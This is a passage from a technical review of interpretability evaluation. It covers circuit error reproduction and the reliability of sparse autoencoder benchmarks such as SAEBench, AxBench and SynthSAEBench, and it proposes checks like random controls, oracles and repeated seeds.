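Some of the gap between agreement on right answers and agreement on errors arises because the model is less sure when it errs, and a small disturbance can change an unsure answer. For one Llama circuit, agreement on right answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% when Zhang and colleagues counted only questions on which the model was about as unsure as on its errors. That is lower than the circuit's 54.9% agreement on the errors. But on the Mary-and-John task, the gap remained after the same adjustment.

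Zhang and colleagues also looked for parts missing from the published circuit. They added 63 combinations of a head and a token position, which raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced on new sentences from 14% to 75%. Agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of a similar kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

Some of the missing information concerned the object being given. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, the circuit predicted the right name again when the added heads received information about "snack" instead of the original object. The algorithm Wang and colleagues described uses only the names, so it can't explain these errors.

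Explanations of errors can carry over to new wording too. *RESCUE* (2026) describes circuits behind recurring reasoning mistakes in two 8-billion-parameter models. Disabling the same circuits on rephrased questions, without searching for circuits again, improved accuracy in all ten combinations of model and mistake type. The average gain was 15 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 46 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

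*RAVEL* and *MIB* could include cases the model gets wrong by scoring each swap against the model's own answers instead of the true facts. If a model wrongly places Perth in New Zealand, copying the country feature from Perth into a prompt about Paris should make the model answer "New Zealand".

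## Whether benchmark scores measure what they claim to measure

Benchmark scores also need checking against known answers. When researchers know that one explanation is better than another, the better one should score higher, and a method that has found nothing should score no better than chance.

SAEs make a good test case because researchers have designed many versions and choose between them largely by benchmark scores. An SAE's encoder computes features, called latents, from an activation vector, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them, using one direction for each latent. The term distinguishes them from the true features, meaning whatever directions the language model uses.

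### Proxy metrics in SAEBench

Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations accurately with few active latents, but this doesn't guarantee that the latents are meaningful. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an SAE of unlimited size could in theory reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent at a time and still reveal nothing about the model. They therefore score SAEs on eight metrics, all of which are proxies because nobody knows a language model's true features.

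| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written description of a latent predicts which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier that sees only one or a few latents detects a labelled concept |
| RAVEL | The average of the Cause and Iso scores |
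| Feature absorption | How often a general latent ("starts with S") stays silent because a more specific one has taken over |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and spares other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting the latents for one concept cures a classifier's bias |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

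To compute SCR, researchers train a classifier to recognise a profession, using biased data, such as data in which everyone in that profession is a man. The classifier can therefore succeed by detecting gender. The researchers then set the latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is the share of the accuracy lost to the bias that this restores. For TPP, they train one classifier for each of several professions and delete the latents that matter most to one of the classifiers. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the others' accuracy.

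Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested groups of latents so that a small group has to reconstruct the activations without the rest. It was somewhat worse at reconstruction than the leading designs, but did best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP at the usual levels of sparsity. This shows that better reconstruction doesn't reliably lead to better results on other metrics. Whether Matryoshka SAEs have better latents depends on what those five metrics measure.

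### Simple baselines in AxBench

SAEs can also be tested on practical tasks. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering, which means making a model bring a concept into its answers. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. To steer with an SAE, they took the latent labelled with the concept and added its direction to the model's activations.

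A language model graded each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent English ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any grade is zero.

| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
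| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

An answer with no zero grades scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means at most 16.5% of the SAE-steered answers were acceptable on all three counts. The average activation on texts with the concept, minus the average on texts without it, was a better steering direction.

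The detection scores are harder to interpret. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised the SAEs' score from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from the labels, which a language model had written, a problem Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier that used only word counts, not the model's activations, also scored 0.914. The test texts evidently contain enough telltale words that a high detection score is weak evidence that a method interprets the model well.

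In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal on steering. They matched latents to the tags that users give Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", discarded latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these latents worked nearly as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting.

The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from a list and used whichever latent had the matching label, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected latents that looked promising. A single steering score combines the quality of the SAE, its labels and the latent selection.

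### Activations made from known features

Neither benchmark compares latents with the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, make this possible by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a direction in a space of 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. To generate one activation vector, their program takes four steps:

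1. It draws a random number for every feature and switches the feature on if the number passes a threshold. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to occur together, and the thresholds make a few features common and most of them rare.
2. It gives each active feature a random strength.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature can stay on only if its parent is on, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one child of the same parent can be on.
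4. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector.

About 34 features are active at a time. The SAE is given only the finished vectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents because they expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than a language model has features.

Two scores then measure recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It pairs latents with true features one to one, in the way that gives the highest total similarity, and averages over the pairs:

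$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|.$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of true features, $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with both directions of length 1. The other score, F1, measures whether latents activate at the right times. Each latent is treated as a detector for the true feature with the closest direction, and the score is the average of the detectors' $F_1$ scores, the same measure as in the chess and Othello tests.

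MCC divides by the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller, so an SAE with 4,096 perfect latents scores 1 even though it lacks three quarters of the features. The score therefore measures how accurately the SAE recovered the features it found, without accounting for those it missed. Random directions would score roughly 0.15 rather than 0, because each is close to some feature by chance.

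Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores despite mediocre reconstruction, which agrees with *SAEBench*. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88. Supervised classifiers trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed. The matching pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse.

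These data fit the assumptions behind SAEs exactly, since every feature is a direction and each activation is a sum of a few of them. An SAE design that fails on these data is unlikely to do well on a real model, but one that succeeds may still do poorly on a real model.

### High reconstruction with few features recovered

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler synthetic test with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity.

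In one version, some features were far more common than others, as seems to be true of language models. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. An SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features partly because the most common 8% account for about 55% of all feature activity in this setup.

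In the other version, all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. The other three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, a popular design, found 3 of the 3,200. With so many latents in so few dimensions, an SAE can apparently approximate most vectors by combining wrong directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested, again matched the true features best, and Matryoshka SAEs matched them worst. The two teams used different training settings and scored the designs slightly differently, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But they show that the ranking of designs can depend on training settings even when the true features are known.

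### SAEs with frozen random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs that could learn less than usual. One had a decoder frozen at random directions, and another had a frozen random encoder. In a third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If a metric measures what an SAE has learned, these SAEs should score much worse on it than ordinary ones.

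Their headline comparison puts the best frozen version close to the trained SAE on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The figures come from different versions, however. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
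| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing but not on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen version nearly matches it on RAVEL but not on probing. Across all the models and designs tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and RAVEL, so "match" is too strong a word for many of these results.

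A frozen decoder is also a poor control for some of the metrics. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the decoder of a real SAE so that latents were paired with the wrong directions. The SAE's sparse probing and automated interpretability scores stayed the same, because those metrics depend only on the encoder. The frozen-decoder and soft-frozen SAEs both have freely trained encoders, so their good scores on these two metrics aren't surprising.

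The frozen encoder is the better test in this case, and it did worse. It scored 0.64 on probing, about the same as the 0.65 Karvonen and colleagues got from raw coordinates of the same layer. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

Doing nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, so the frozen decoder kept only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over that baseline. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. Frozen versions came close to these scores, mainly because the trained SAEs were barely above the baseline.

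### How much the soft-frozen version can learn

The soft-frozen SAE has the strongest result on RAVEL, but an obvious objection is that it can still learn. Korznikov and colleagues reply that a decoder direction kept near a random starting point will almost never be able to align with a given true feature. They put the probability that any of the 73,728 latents could do so below $10^{-315}$.

That calculation rules out close alignment, but partial alignment may be enough. If $w_0$ is the starting direction and $f$ is a true feature at right angles to it, the constraint allows

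$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f,$$

which has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this latent would be far from random.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. Combining those results with their fully frozen decoder, which started from the same kind of random directions, gives a useful series:

| Required similarity to the starting point | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 (frozen) |
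|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible similarity to a feature at right angles | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| RAVEL | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The RAVEL score falls as the decoder is allowed to learn less, and most of the drop comes with the last restriction. This suggests that RAVEL responds to what the decoder has learned. Probing scores show no such trend, which is expected because probing ignores the decoder.

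They also reply that ordinary SAEs stay near their starting points. One SAE had reached most of its final reconstruction quality a tenth of the way through training, when its decoder directions still had similarities of around 0.8 to their random initial values. But if so, the soft-frozen SAE is closer to an ordinary SAE with a mild restriction than to a random baseline, and its good scores are less worrying.

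The study still supports the narrower conclusion that a good score on these metrics doesn't guarantee that an SAE found the model's features. The synthetic results and the small gaps in probing are better evidence for this than the RAVEL comparison. Korznikov and colleagues describe the study as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs.

### Five requirements for a metric

Chanin, who also worked on *SAEBench* and *SynthSAEBench*, audited six of the metrics against five requirements:

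1. The score tracks known quality where researchers can compute it.
2. The score rises as an SAE trains.
3. Repeating the evaluation with another random seed gives nearly the same score.
4. Differences between SAEs are clearly larger than the metric's own fluctuations.
5. The ranking of SAEs doesn't depend on settings that should be interchangeable.

To test the third, Chanin evaluated the same SAE five times with different seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two SAEs evaluated once each have to differ by about $3.93s$ to be significantly different at the 5% level.

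| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, Cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
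| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

By this standard, the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in Korznikov and colleagues' probing comparison would be too small to detect with one evaluation of each SAE.

Noise matters most when the SAEs being compared are similar, as they usually are when someone is trying to improve a design. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those 7 measured reconstruction. On SCR with 10 latents deleted, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. The metrics agreed moderately when Chanin compared very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 for the similar ones.

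### Two metrics that failed

SCR and TPP did worst. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as the SAEs trained. With the standard 10 deleted, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs in the main training experiment.

A score that falls during training doesn't by itself show that the metric is flawed. Training improves reconstruction, but results from Matryoshka SAEs suggest that the SAE with the best reconstruction doesn't always have the best latents. An SAE could in principle get worse at separating concepts as it trains, and its score on a good metric should then fall.

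The synthetic data provide a more direct test. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the *SynthSAEBench* activations and built artificial versions of probing, SCR and TPP. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and MCC. A metric that measures quality should have a high positive correlation in the rows for common features. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumes they learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. The rarer features serve as known negatives, so scores on them shouldn't correlate with MCC.

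| Metric | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, common features (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, rare features | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, common features (10, 100 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features (10, 100 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing behaves roughly as it should. TPP tracks quality better on features that the SAEs should have missed than on those they should have learned. SCR gives reasonable scores at its standard setting, but when researchers delete more latents, better SAEs get lower scores.

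Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, made of the 4,096 most common true features with exactly the right activity. Even at the standard setting, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is possibly because a perfect dictionary has only one latent for the unwanted concept, so deleting ten latents also removes nine others, some of which the classifier may need.

The evidence against TPP is weaker than it looks in the table. On three variants of the synthetic data, TPP's correlation with MCC for common features was between 0.65 and 0.77. But each variant had only nine SAEs, including the perfect one and three deliberately broken ones, which makes a high correlation easier to get. SCR's correlation varied even more between versions of the data, from 0.90 to −0.10 among the trained SAEs. Still, TPP's noise at its standard setting is by itself a good reason not to rely on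 it.

These failures remove two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs did best in *SAEBench*. The case for Matryoshka SAEs now depends on absorption, which Chanin did not audit, and on probing, RAVEL and the synthetic scores.

### What a stable score can hide

Chanin found probing on 113 datasets to be the most reliable metric, and attributes this to the number of datasets and a more careful way of fitting the classifiers. The metric distinguished very different SAEs throughout training but was still poor at distinguishing similar ones. The synthetic test validates the general method but not those datasets, because artificial activations have no text to label.

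An SAE can also get a high probing score without having learned anything, so the score alone can mislead. An SAE with random weights and the same number of active latents as a trained SAE scored 0.745 on the 113 datasets, while the trained SAE scored 0.881.

Automated interpretability has a similar problem. For each latent, *SAEBench* shows a language model 14 texts, of which 10 are random and 4 activate the latent. If the score is plain accuracy, a judge that ignored the description and always answered "no" would score about 0.71. The random SAE scored 0.694 and the real one 0.790, so the real SAE would be only modestly better than that judge. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, which lowers the score for always answering "no" to 0.5.

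RAVEL's combined score was among the most stable, but its two parts varied much more. Over the five seeds, the standard deviation was 0.019 for Cause and 0.018 for Iso, but only 0.001 for their average. This is possible only if one part rises by about as much as the other falls. Each run apparently settles on a different balance between changing the target attribute and leaving other attributes alone, which the average hides. Researchers who use the combined score should also report both parts.

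Chanin couldn't test RAVEL on synthetic data because it requires a language model that answers questions. As a partial substitute, Chanin ran it on the shuffled and random SAEs, which scored 0.29 against 0.70 for the intact one, and counted this as a pass for RAVEL. But 0.29 is far below the 0.5 that leaving the activation unchanged would score. *SAEBench*'s version of RAVEL inserts the SAE's reconstruction into the model without correcting its errors, so a scrambled SAE damages the activation whichever latents researchers swap. The low score may therefore reflect bad reconstruction more than a failure to separate concepts.

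### Checks for a benchmark

The problems above suggest five checks that designers can run before they publish a ranking.

| Check | What to do | What it revealed here |
|---|---|---|
| Random control | Score a version of the method that can't have learned anything relevant | Random SAEs score about 0.75 on probing |
| Perfect oracle | Score the known right answer | SCR prefers 11 imperfect SAEs to a perfect one |
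| Trivial baseline | Score doing nothing, a constant answer or a method that ignores the model | Counting words detects *AxBench*'s concepts almost as well as the best methods |
| Repeated seeds | Repeat both the training and the evaluation | Three seeds gave three different winners on SCR |
| Known-negative task | Test for something that the method should not find | TPP tracks quality better on features that the SAEs had no room for |

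Some benchmarks already include one or two of these checks. *MIB* reports scores for random circuits, and *Pando* includes programs that don't use the model's internals. *CausalGym*'s arbitrary words, "dog" and "give", serve as a known-negative task. The comparison between known circuits and altered ones was an oracle check, and it revealed a problem with the faithfulness score based on zeroing activations.

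The random control needs the most care, because it has to be random in the part of the model that the metric uses. For example, a control with a frozen random decoder can test RAVEL but not probing, which doesn't use the decoder. The control should also be damaged as little as possible, or a metric can pass by detecting damage unrelated to the property in question.

A perfect oracle is often the hardest reference point to supply, and RAVEL still lacks one. The best supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues tried scored 0.87 on their version of RAVEL. That score is a useful target, but a higher one may be possible. Researchers could build an oracle by training a small model to store a city's country and language in separate, known directions, much as Gupta and colleagues trained networks to contain chosen circuits. If swapping those directions did not get the top score, the benchmark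 would be at fault.
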